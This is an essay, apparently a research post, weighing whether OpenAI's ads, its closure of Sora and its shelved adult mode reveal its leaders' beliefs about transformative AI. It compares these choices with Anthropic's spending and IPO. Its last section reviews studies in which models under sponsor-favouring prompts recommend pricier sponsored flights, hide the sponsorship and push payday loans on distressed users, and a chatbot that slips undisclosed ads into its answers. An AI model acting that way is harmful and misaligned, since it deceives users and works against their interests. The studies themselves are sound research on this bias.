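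Suppose people who believe AI will transform the world run 100 companies, and sceptics run another 100. If 10% of the believers and 90% of the sceptics would sell ads, then 100 companies sell ads, and believers run 10 of them. (All the percentages here are illustrative.) An observer who sees a company selling ads should lower the chance that a believer runs it from 50% to 10%.

Now suppose that 70% of the believers and, as before, 90% of the sceptics would sell ads. Then 160 companies sell ads, and believers run 70 of them, or about 44%. The ads are still evidence against belief, but only weak evidence.

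With B for "the leaders are believers" and A for "the company sells ads", the rule is:

P(B | A) = P(A | B) × P(B) / [P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)]

A quicker method uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the leaders are believers divided by its probability if they are sceptics. If 90% of sceptics would sell ads, the ratio is one ninth when 10% of believers would and seven ninths when 70% would. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who was 80% confident that OpenAI's leaders were believers (odds of 4 to 1) would drop to 31% with a ratio of one ninth, but only to 76% with seven ninths.

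Along with the ads, critics often cite Sora and the plan to allow erotica. If the three were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of seven ninths, together they would lower an observer's confidence from 50% to 32%. But a shortage of money could explain all three, and someone who already knows about the shortage learns little from the second and third.

The percentages also have to describe companies in similar circumstances. Suppose 70% of believers and 90% of sceptics would sell ads. Out of 100 of each, 30 believers and 10 sceptics would refuse, so a refusal should raise the observer's confidence that a company is a believer from 50% to 75%. Anthropic's refusal deserves much less weight than that, because ads would add little to what it earns from businesses.

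Most people accept that a company with a billion users would sell advertising if it doubted that AI will transform the world, but they disagree about what it would do if it believed that.

### Why a believer might need money now

Suppose a company's leaders are certain that in five years they will own an invention worth $1 trillion. If banks were equally certain, the company could borrow all it needed today and repay the loans later. But banks can't check the forecast, and if it proved wrong they would have little to seize, since an AI model loses much of its value when competitors release better ones. So even if the forecast is right, the company can't yet spend the money its invention will bring, a problem economists call a financing constraint.

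Sacra puts OpenAI's revolving credit facility, a loan it can draw on and repay as it likes, at about $4.7 billion in March 2026. That is less than 1% of the roughly $690 billion in its cloud contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Sacra also cites a *Financial Times* report from September that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in from 2026 to 2030. That projection presumably includes the advertising revenue OpenAI hopes for, so the gap would be wider without ads.

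Suppliers have eased the constraint a little. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend the money on Nvidia's hardware. Critics quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth* called this arrangement circular. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential supplier financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. But supplier financing mostly pays for what the supplier sells, and the AI company still has to make the later payments.

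OpenAI's main alternative to ad revenue is to sell shares, and it raised $122 billion that way in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. But confidence in AI is a reason to prefer revenue to selling shares. If leaders think their company will soon be worth ten times its present price, they would consider $2 billion of its shares to be worth $20 billion, and would rather earn the $2 billion from ads if they could. They should be glad to sell shares if they think the current price is too high.

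### When a business is worth taking on

When a company with limited compute, staff and public trust starts a new business, it has to take those resources from other uses. It should do so only if they would produce more value in the new business than elsewhere, counting progress towards transformative AI as part of that value.

Let R be the revenue of the business and C the amount it spends on compute. Let v be the value that each dollar of compute would produce in its best other use, which might be research. S is the value its staff would have produced elsewhere, and L is the cost of any trust it loses. If the company is short of cash and would spend the new revenue on compute, that revenue is worth v × R. The business is then worth taking on when:

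v × R > v × C + S + L

Believers think compute is extremely valuable for research, so they have a high v, the value they place on a dollar of compute. They can still favour ads, because v multiplies the revenue as well as the cost. Suppose an advertising business brings in $2 billion and uses $0.5 billion of compute. Sceptics who value a dollar of compute at $1.20 gain $1.8 billion from it, and believers who value it at $10 gain $15 billion, before counting staff and any loss of trust. If a video feed brings in $0.1 billion and uses $1 billion of compute, the sceptics lose about $1.1 billion and the believers lose $9 billion.

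A company that believes AI will transform the world therefore has a stronger reason to keep businesses that pay for more compute than they use, and to drop those that don't. This fits what OpenAI did in March 2026, when it closed Sora, which used a great deal of compute and earned little, and kept testing ads, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*.

A company that believes AI will transform the world could still decide against ads because they might drive away users and staff who stop trusting it. If distrust reduced OpenAI's $50 billion run rate by 4%, the loss would cancel out all of its advertising revenue at the pre-holiday pace. The company might also worry about researchers resigning, as Hitzig did, since their work would matter more if transformative AI were close. There is no good public measure of either effect.

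The rule also assumes that the company can turn money into compute in time. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic acknowledged in its listing prospectus that cloud providers had sometimes refused to supply as much compute as it wanted. Giving compute to free users makes less sense when it is harder to get than cash. At developer prices, ads pay for only a few answers per user a week, whereas a business customer pays for every answer. A company like Anthropic, with plenty of business customers and not enough compute, would do better to serve those customers first. OpenAI was already serving its free users, so adding ads took little extra compute.

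The timing of revenue matters most to leaders who expect transformative AI within a year or so. OpenAI will probably earn less than $1 billion from ads in 2026, and much of the compute that money could buy would arrive too late to help. Perhaps only 30% of such leaders would run ads. If 90% of other leaders would, then an observer who is 50% confident that a company's leaders expect transformative AI that soon should drop to 25% after seeing the company run ads. Hassabis drew roughly this inference at Davos, and it is reasonable when applied to anyone who claims that AGI in a strong sense is months away.

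Newport's conclusion was broader, and the evidence for it is weaker. Leaders have strong reasons to sell ads if they expect transformative AI in five years, already serve a billion people for free and owe hundreds of billions of dollars for compute. For such leaders, 70% is a much more plausible figure than 10%, and the true figure may be higher.

### Contracts, research budgets and share sales

Advertising costs little to start and is easy to drop, so a company's choice to sell ads reveals less about its leaders' expectations than a decision that would ruin the company if those expectations were wrong.

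OpenAI's three big cloud contracts total almost fourteen years of revenue at its current run rate. The second largest, after Oracle's, is a commitment to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft. OpenAI made it in October 2025, the month Newport argued that the company had realised its technology was not powerful enough. The commitment was part of a wider bargain in which Microsoft gave up some of its rights, so OpenAI may have agreed to buy more than it otherwise wanted. But in February 2026, the month it began testing ads, OpenAI also added $100 billion to its contract with Amazon, which it would have had little reason to do if it had given up on rapid growth.

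Anthropic's spending commitments are better documented because it filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Published totals vary with what each writer counts. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives roughly $800 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion and says Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that, or about $441 billion, even if it never uses the capacity. Franzen notes that many of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, have made no long-term commitment, and that 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from usage-based sales.

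These contracts show that the leaders expect demand to grow enormously, but signing them could make sense without an industrial revolution. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $441 billion in six or seven years, and some of its contracts last as long as twenty. Someone who expected AI to become as ordinary and lucrative as cloud computing might sign such contracts too. If demand disappoints, shareholders and suppliers will bear most of the losses, so an ambitious executive might take the gamble with only a modest chance of success.

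How a company divides its compute between research and customers is also a clue to its beliefs. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was about $8.9 billion, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of it went on serving customers. Without the rest of that bill, Anthropic's operating loss of $693 million would have been a profit of more than $5 billion. The research share also seems to have grown. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, estimated from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and $2.7 billion, or 40% of the total, on serving customers.

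However, a large research budget doesn't necessarily mean that a company has high expectations for AI. According to Epoch AI's figures from the listing documents of two Chinese developers, research took about 79% of recorded compute spending at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai. Those shares probably reflect how few paying customers the companies had more than their leaders' hopes. Companies also spend on research to keep up with competitors. Anthropic could not have kept that $5 billion for long, because customers would have left as rival models overtook Claude.

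OpenAI hasn't published a comparable breakdown, so outsiders can check Altman's claim that research comes first only against estimates such as those in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five of the largest developers. The growth in OpenAI's total computing power is clearer. Epoch AI estimates that the total roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Some of the added computing power served users, whose numbers were also growing quickly.

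Share sales are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's public offering, which closed on November 20, 2026, the company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion in total. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at that price at $1.5 trillion, and *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) called the offering the largest ever. But before the sale Anthropic already held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments by Tully's count, or $131 billion by Mowshowitz's.

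Caution is enough to explain why Anthropic sold a large number of shares, even if its leaders thought the company would soon be worth many times $1.5 trillion and the price was therefore very low. Its reserves, including the new money, cover only about half of the payments it cannot cancel. OpenAI's employees have sold about $7 billion of their shares, less than 1% of the company at the price they received. People with nearly all their wealth in one company often sell some of it, even when they expect the price to rise.

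A company's statements to investors are also evidence of its beliefs, and a prospectus deserves more weight than an interview because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. Anthropic's prospectus describes a future "country of geniuses in a data center", with millions of copies of Claude working at once on assignments that last for weeks. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the prospectus also warns that no single insurer might be able to cover an AI catastrophe. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

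None of this shows what Anthropic's leaders privately think. Grand ambitions attract investors, and lawyers like to list every possible risk because having warned investors is a defence in court. But Mowshowitz also noticed the company trying to sound as normal as it could and playing down the dangers. Still, Anthropic has told investors in a legal document that its business depends on AI that improves itself, which makes such talk harder to dismiss as something executives say only at conferences.

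### Four companies compared

If a company's choice about advertising were a good guide to its beliefs about AI, companies with similar expectations would make similar choices. The table compares OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a much smaller company, Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024 and said its first product would be superintelligence.

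| Company | Advertising | Revenue | What pays for its research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In ChatGPT since February 2026 | $6.7 billion received in the second quarter of 2026; run rate of about $50 billion in October and November | Share sales, subscriptions and business customers, with a small contribution from ads |
| Anthropic | None in Claude | $11.6 billion received in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third | Business customers and share sales |
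| Google | Its main business for more than two decades | Mostly from advertising | Profits from the rest of the company |
| Safe Superintelligence | None | No product to sell | Investors |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which Mowshowitz takes from Bloomberg, amounts to about $67 billion a year. That is well above OpenAI's run rate, though Anthropic's way of counting sales through cloud providers makes the gap look wider than it is. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate about $20 billion below the roughly $70 billion given in earlier accounts.

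Anthropic's revenue has also risen sharply relative to its spending on compute. In the last quarter of 2025 it took in less than it spent on compute, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was taking in slightly more than two dollars for every dollar spent. Amodei had said in an interview, quoted by Fortune (2026), that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center". Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and OpenAI had 1.9, according to an OpenAI memo to investors reported by Quartz (2026). So a company whose leader expects AI to transform the economy very soon can also care a great deal about ordinary commercial success. Anthropic found that success by selling to businesses, so it didn't need ads.

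We can learn almost nothing about Google's leaders' views on AI from its ads, because the company was selling them long before it had an assistant. But Hassabis's laboratory can draw on the profits from those ads, and OpenAI has no similar profits. If OpenAI had owned a search engine, it might have waited longer to put ads in ChatGPT, even with the same expectations about AGI.

Safe Superintelligence comes closest to what the critics say a believer should do, since it set out to work only on its goal and ignore other opportunities. OpenAI was in much the same position in 2019, when Altman told investors that he would ask a future AGI how to make money. But Safe Superintelligence raised about $3 billion in its first year, while OpenAI raised forty times as much in a single round. Whether that difference matters depends on what transformative AI still requires. A company that thinks a few new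 ideas are missing can work with a small budget and no customers, while one that thinks the main requirement is vastly more compute needs customers as soon as possible. A company's decision to sell ads may therefore be better evidence of how it expects to reach transformative AI than of when it expects to get there.

### What followed the supposed stall

The boldest explanation for OpenAI's turn to ads and entertainment was that AI progress had stalled by late 2025. Unlike claims about private beliefs, this one can be checked against how later models performed.

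The Remote Labor Index is useful because it measures something close to what Green said AI was supposed to sell. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent then met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored about 21% in the same table, so the improvement was not limited to Anthropic, the company without ads.

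In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Progress had not stalled, so anyone who inferred from Sora or the plans for ads that the technology had reached its limits was wrong.

Models can improve very quickly without their makers' revenue growing as quickly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The freelance projects in the index have a brief and a deliverable, whereas most jobs also involve colleagues, responsibility and work that nobody has written down. Even on these projects, the best model fell short of the professional more than half the time. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis brings in hardly any money, and OpenAI's total run rate stayed at about $50 billion for two months in the same autumn.

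The later progress also does not prove what OpenAI's leaders thought in October 2025. They could have been pessimistic then and surprised afterwards. But if pessimism had led them to advertising, better results should have made them less interested in it. Instead, OpenAI expanded its ads from a test in one country to a run rate of about $2 billion while its models were improving so much. It opened another 26 countries to advertisers the month after its president said it was reasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun.

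## What happened to the entertainment products

While OpenAI's advertising grew through 2026, its entertainment products did badly. It closed Sora, its video app, six months after launching it, and by September 2026, almost a year after announcing an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT, had still not released it. Other companies carried on with AI-generated videos and artificial companions.

### Sora's six months

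OpenAI launched the Sora app on September 30, 2025, by invitation only, for iPhone users in the United States and Canada. Meta had announced Vibes, its own feed of AI videos, the week before, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). Sora users typed a description and received a ten-second video with sound a few minutes later. They could also record their face and voice once, then put themselves into any scene or let their friends do so.

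OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), presented the model as progress towards AI that understands the physical world, and the app as a way to have fun in the meantime. OpenAI said it was not optimising for time spent in the feed. Its only plan for making money was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded the available compute. Jin and Toonkel's *Wall Street Journal* investigation, *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (2026), reported that some employees still worried that a social app built around engagement would damage the company's brand.

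Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, and went to the top of Apple's App Store. Its popularity didn't last.

| | Oct 2025 | Nov 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2026 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads (millions) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | about 1 |

The figures up to January are estimates by the analytics firm Appfigures, as reported in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. The February figure comes from Sacra's *Why Sora failed*. Many people who downloaded the app also stopped opening it. Jin and Toonkel cite data from the app and web traffic firm Similarweb showing that users peaked at about a million soon after launch and later fell below 500,000. These are probably daily users, because Sacra puts the monthly number at about 5 million.

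### What Sora cost to run

Published estimates of Sora's running costs range from about $1 million to $15 million a day. The higher figure, from Forbes as reported in Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*, depends on an analyst's estimate that each ten-second video cost OpenAI about $1.30. Sacra equates that cost to 40 minutes of work by one AI chip, which implies a price of about $1.95 per chip-hour.

The cost per video is plausible, but $15 million a day would pay for about 11.5 million videos. Even if all 5 million monthly users had opened the app every day, each would have had to make more than two videos a day. That spending would also have been about 60% of OpenAI's average daily computing costs in 2025, if the $9 billion estimate for the year is right.

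The best available figure for Sora's losses is roughly $1 million a day, which a person familiar with the matter gave to Jin and Toonkel for their report in the *Journal*. This is a single unnamed source, but one who probably had access to figures that Forbes had to guess. The amount also fits the estimated cost per video, since $1 million would pay for about 770,000 videos a day, or one or two for each daily user.

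Sora's loss of $1 million a day would have been about 4% of OpenAI's average computing costs in 2025, which fits Altman's statement that it would get only a small part of the company's compute. But that figure may not include the cost of training video models. Jin and Toonkel report that some OpenAI researchers, who can see how the company divides its chips between teams, were surprised by how many the Sora team had. Video brought in little money and did nothing to improve the company's language models.

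Users spent $367,000 in the app in January 2026, down from a peak of $540,000 in December, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*. January's spending was less than $12,000 a day, or about 1% of the reported loss. Total spending by then was $1.4 million, roughly 15 cents per download. These figures leave out what developers paid to use the model and what people paid for ChatGPT subscriptions partly to get its video features.

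### Why ads suit text better than generated video

At OpenAI's prices for developers, a typical text answer costs about 0.7 cents. A video at $1.30 costs nearly 190 times as much, and Sacra, in a rougher comparison, estimates that a video takes about 100 times as much compute. An ad that earns 4 cents covers several text answers, but paying for one video would take 33 such ads.

TikTok and Instagram avoid this cost because people film and upload videos for free. Storing and delivering the videos is cheap enough that, as Newport pointed out, TikTok can afford to pay some creators. It can also wait to see whether a video attracts an audience before paying anyone. OpenAI had to pay for the compute as soon as someone asked for a video, even if that person then deleted it.

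Suppose ads in a video feed earn $5 for every thousand views. A $1.30 video then needs 260 views to pay for itself, or 1,040 if its creator made three failed attempts first. A video that a million people watch earns $5,000, so the cost of making it hardly matters, but a joke that three friends watch, which was Altman's example, earns 1.5 cents.

The videos that became popular were often watched elsewhere. Sacra notes that people mostly watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok, which have billions of users. OpenAI therefore paid to make videos that could earn advertising money for its competitors.

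Charging users did not solve the problem either. OpenAI gave Sora users 30 free videos a day and sold them ten more for about $4, or 40 cents each. Even if the real cost was half the analyst's estimate, OpenAI would still have lost about 25 cents on every video it sold.

### The Disney deal and the closure

In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for three years, for use in Sora and ChatGPT's image generator. It also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, become a major customer and show selected Sora videos on its streaming service. But Disney said in its announcement the two companies still had to negotiate final agreements.

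OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would close Sora. The Disney deal fell through before any money changed hands, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Jin and Toonkel report that many Disney executives found out less than an hour before the announcement. Altman said he had warned Disney's outgoing and incoming chief executives, and that the companies were still discussing other ways to work together.

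The Sora app closed on April 26, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives September 24 as the closing date for the version sold to developers. OpenAI also dropped its plans for video in ChatGPT and cancelled training of a new video model. It moved the Sora team to research on simulating the physical world, which it hoped would help with robotics.

Altman explained the decision in an interview quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. He said OpenAI needed its compute and staff for the next generation of "automated researchers and companies" because something very important, which he had not expected three or six months earlier, was about to happen with AI agents. He compared the decision to OpenAI's choice years earlier to close robotics and other promising projects and concentrate on GPT-3, an early language model. In *The Power and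 Responsibility of Sam Altman*, Segall's summary of the podcast interview, Altman describes a near future in which automated AI researchers could fit a decade of scientific discovery into one year.

Simo, the head of applications, had given staff a more ordinary reason earlier that month. She wanted the company to concentrate on productivity, especially for businesses. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she told them, according to Gizmodo. Jin and Toonkel report that OpenAI was about to finish a new model, code-named Spud, and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. Anthropic was well ahead in the market for those products.

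These explanations are compatible, because an agent that writes software for customers can also help write software for AI research. But they suggest different motives, since Altman was talking about preparing for AI that could transform science and Simo was talking about winning business customers.

Around the same time, OpenAI also abandoned a planned social network, according to Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, and scaled back its plans to handle purchases inside ChatGPT, Axios reported.

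### ChatGPT's adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who verified their age. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). OpenAI delayed the feature twice and had put it on hold indefinitely by March 25, 2026, the day after it announced Sora's closure.

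OpenAI shelved its plan for an erotic ChatGPT after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI wanted to do long-term research on how intimate conversations with AI affect people. The feature still had no launch date in early September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

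TechSpot reports that OpenAI gave the same reason for its decision on the adult mode as for Sora, that it was refocusing on other products. But a shortage of compute explains much less here, because an erotic text conversation takes about as much compute as any other. Lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users, including teenagers, probably mattered more. With an adult mode, OpenAI would have depended heavily on its ability to tell adults from minors.

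Newport had cited the plan as a sign that OpenAI was looking for quick money. If so, its investors thought the plan was too much trouble for the money it would bring in.

### The companies that carried on

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform* noted that Meta kept Vibes going after Sora closed. Similarweb estimated that the Meta AI app, which contains Vibes, had 2.7 million daily users in mid-October 2025, up from about 775,000 four weeks earlier. Some of them came for the assistant, so the estimate is an upper limit on how many used Vibes in the app. Meta also lets people post Vibes videos to Instagram and Facebook, where it already sells ads. If a video becomes popular there, Meta earns the advertising money, which OpenAI would have missed with a Sora video.

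Google has a similar advantage with its Veo video models because it owns YouTube. In September 2025 it began offering a fast version of Veo 3 free to people who make YouTube's short videos. It also sells the technology to developers and businesses. After a price cut mentioned in Maginative's *OpenAI launches Sora 2*, the standard model cost 40 cents a second that month, or $3.20 for an eight-second video. A company making a commercial can easily afford that, but it's probably too expensive for someone making a joke for friends.

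xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated companions to its Grok assistant in July 2025. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious anime character. They came with a $30 monthly subscription, so it is hard to separate what they earned from what the rest of Grok earned. The following month xAI released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. In January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and regulators in several countries began investigations.

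Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, shows what AI companions can earn as a standalone business. It had about 20 million monthly users in 2025 and expected annualized revenue from subscriptions and ads to reach about $50 million by the end of the year, or about $2.50 per user. OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 was more than 400 times as large. In November 2025, after lawsuits over harm to teenagers, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

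Entertainment has therefore survived mainly at companies that could attach it to something else, such as an existing advertising business or a subscription. The companies' expectations for AI don't explain the pattern very well, since Musk and Zuckerberg both predict superintelligence and both kept making AI entertainment.

### Two explanations for closing Sora

When compute ran short, OpenAI closed Sora, kept the ads and gave priority to agents that write software and do research. A company that expected a great deal from its research would do this. Newport thought OpenAI had turned to videos and ads because its technology was not powerful enough to transform the economy, but in that case one would expect it to protect Sora, its most attention-grabbing product.

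An ordinary software company would probably have closed Sora too. The app had lost half its users, was losing money every day and had attracted complaints about deepfakes and copyright. OpenAI was also considering going public as early as the last quarter of 2026, and a loss-making product with legal problems would not have helped the share sale. Fortune (2026) argued that OpenAI was unlikely to have dropped Sora so quickly if it had thought the app had an important future.

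Suppose a company that expected to transform the economy had a 95% chance of closing a product in Sora's position, and an ordinary company had an 85% chance. Someone who was 50% confident that OpenAI was the first kind of company should then be only 53% confident after learning that Sora had closed.

The lost $1 billion Disney investment would have covered Sora's losses of $1 million a day for almost three years. OpenAI's willingness to risk losing it is some evidence that chips were scarcer than cash. But $1 billion was less than 1% of what OpenAI raised that spring, and chips could have been scarce because business customers wanted them, regardless of what OpenAI expected from its research.

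A better test would be an entertainment product that was popular and profitable at a time when OpenAI could not buy more compute. An ordinary company would keep the product, but one convinced that its research was about to transform the world might close it and give the chips to its researchers. The closest case so far is ChatGPT's image generator, which is very popular. OpenAI has kept it and now uses it to show ads. That slightly favours the ordinary explanation, though an image takes far less compute than a video, so OpenAI had less to gain by closing it.

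The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was planning to bring Sora back, which may soon provide another test. A version that film studios paid for in full would fit either explanation. But if OpenAI launched another free video feed while still short of compute for research, Altman's account of why he closed the first one would be much harder to believe.

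## Whether payment changes what assistants say

Brin and Page feared that payment would bias search results in ways nobody could see. The same fear now applies to ChatGPT, which shows ads. How justified it is depends on which part of the process the advertiser's payment affects.

### Beside the answer, inside it, or behind it

The largest services place ads beside answers that they write without regard to the advertiser. OpenAI puts labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers, and Microsoft separates Copilot's ads from its replies. According to Qiu and Mei, Google's search and shopping ads can appear above or below AI Overviews and, in some markets, within them, though Google still sells these ads through its usual auctions.

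A company can also write the ad into the answer, for example by mentioning a particular desk in advice about a sore back. Researchers have built many systems that do this, but Qiu and Mei knew of no major company that openly sold such mentions, although Musk had promised to sell them in Grok.

Finally, a company can train or instruct the model to favour a sponsor, and the answer may then contain nothing that looks like an ad. Instructing a model takes only a few sentences in its system prompt, the text an operator gives it before the user's first message. No maker of a leading general assistant has said it trains or instructs its model this way. But travel sites and shops such as Expedia and Amazon run assistants that recommend products on their own platforms, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* that these assistants already have to balance the customer's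 interest against the company's profit.

### What models do when an operator has sponsors

Wu and colleagues tested 23 models from seven families as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour a few airlines that paid the site a commission, but let it decide. When a user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar unsponsored one at roughly half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. They picked the sponsored airlines at random so that a model's bias towards particular airlines would not affect the result.

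Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to users who seemed well off from their requests, and 49% of the time to users who seemed poorer.

In a follow-up, the researchers told the models how large the commission was and how much money the user had. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

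log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = a + b × (cₙ − cₛ) / w + g × r × cₛ

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The number a measures a model's general leaning towards the sponsor, b its sensitivity to how much the extra cost matters to the user, and g its sensitivity to what the company earns. Most models leaned moderately or strongly towards the sponsor and took the user's wealth into account, but they responded less consistently to the commission.

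In a further experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in more than 80% of trials. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in any model's replies. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and omitted the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever described the sponsored flight as the better one, but it did not disclose the sponsorship in at least 95% of the replies that mentioned the flight. One possible reason is that models learn to treat an operator's instructions as confidential.

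When the prompt told models whose side to take, most shifted their recommendations in that direction, though not completely. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time, even when told to consider only the customer.

### The same experiments on twelve models

In *Just Ask for a Table* (May 2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the work on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and reproduced the main result. The ten models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the OpenAI models did so in 53%.

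The researchers also varied the commission and the user's wealth for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It recommended the sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the user had $500, and in 88% to 93% when the user had $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed these rates by only a few percentage points, so the operator's request mattered much more than the size of the commission. A model like this gains nothing from the commission, so any bias depends on what its operator tells it or trains it to do.

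Maier and colleagues then added a sentence to the user's message. The table gives the share of trials in which the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
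| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request gave the paper its title, but the table may contribute little to the result. The request also includes an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which works almost as well without the table. That instruction is enough for flights because they differed mainly in price. Choosing a therapist or a laptop is harder to reduce to one number, and a comparison table doesn't protect the user if the assistant leaves out the best option.

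Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. In one experiment, they used a system prompt to instruct the model to promote payday lenders, which make short loans at very high interest, to a user who described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 of their trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers think only safety training would help here, and doubt that better-informed users or price-comparison sites would, because someone in that position is unlikely to shop around.

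In the original study, GPT-5.1 recommended payday loans 71% of the time. The figures for these loans are probably somewhat too high, because a program counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as a recommendation, even if the reply was a warning. The researchers read 30 replies and estimated that the resulting error was below 2%, but even finding no errors in 30 replies would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

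The other percentages are also less exact than they look, because another AI model classified the replies. GPT-4o classified 47% of the same 1,000 replies as recommending the sponsored flight, while its smaller version classified 71% that way. Classifications differed even more on whether a reply had concealed the sponsorship. The effect of the extra sentence is more certain, since it was large whichever model classified the replies.

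All these models are now old, and newer ones may behave better or worse. More importantly, the experiments began by giving the model a reason to favour someone. They show that an operator could easily bias many models with instructions of this kind, but OpenAI says it gives ChatGPT no such instructions.

### Whether people notice ads in the text

In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its answers, and tested it on 179 people without warning them about the ads. Participants had trouble spotting the ads, and those who used GPT-4o with hidden ads rated it as more helpful than did those who used it without any. An early version of the study found that inserting ads lowered the model's scores by only about 2% on some standard tests. So neither complaints nor ordinary quality checks can be relied on to expose such ads.

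Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Qin and others in which an ad disclosure reduced people's trust in the AI because it seemed less neutral, even though the ad was for a product they had asked about. A company that discloses its ads therefore loses trust that it could have kept by hiding them, at least until someone found out.

The evidence on how much a chatbot can change what people buy is less direct. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati and colleagues asked 800 people to compare AI-written and human-written ads that used persuasive techniques such as appeals to authority or scarcity. People preferred the AI-written ads 59% of the time. An earlier test with 400 people, using ads tailored to personality, found no clear preference. Maier and colleagues also cite a trial in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was about 1.8 times as persuasive as human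 debaters. But liking an ad or changing one's mind in a debate costs nothing, while a desk costs several hundred dollars, so we can't tell from these results how many extra desks a persuasive assistant would sell.

### Where readers would rather have the ad

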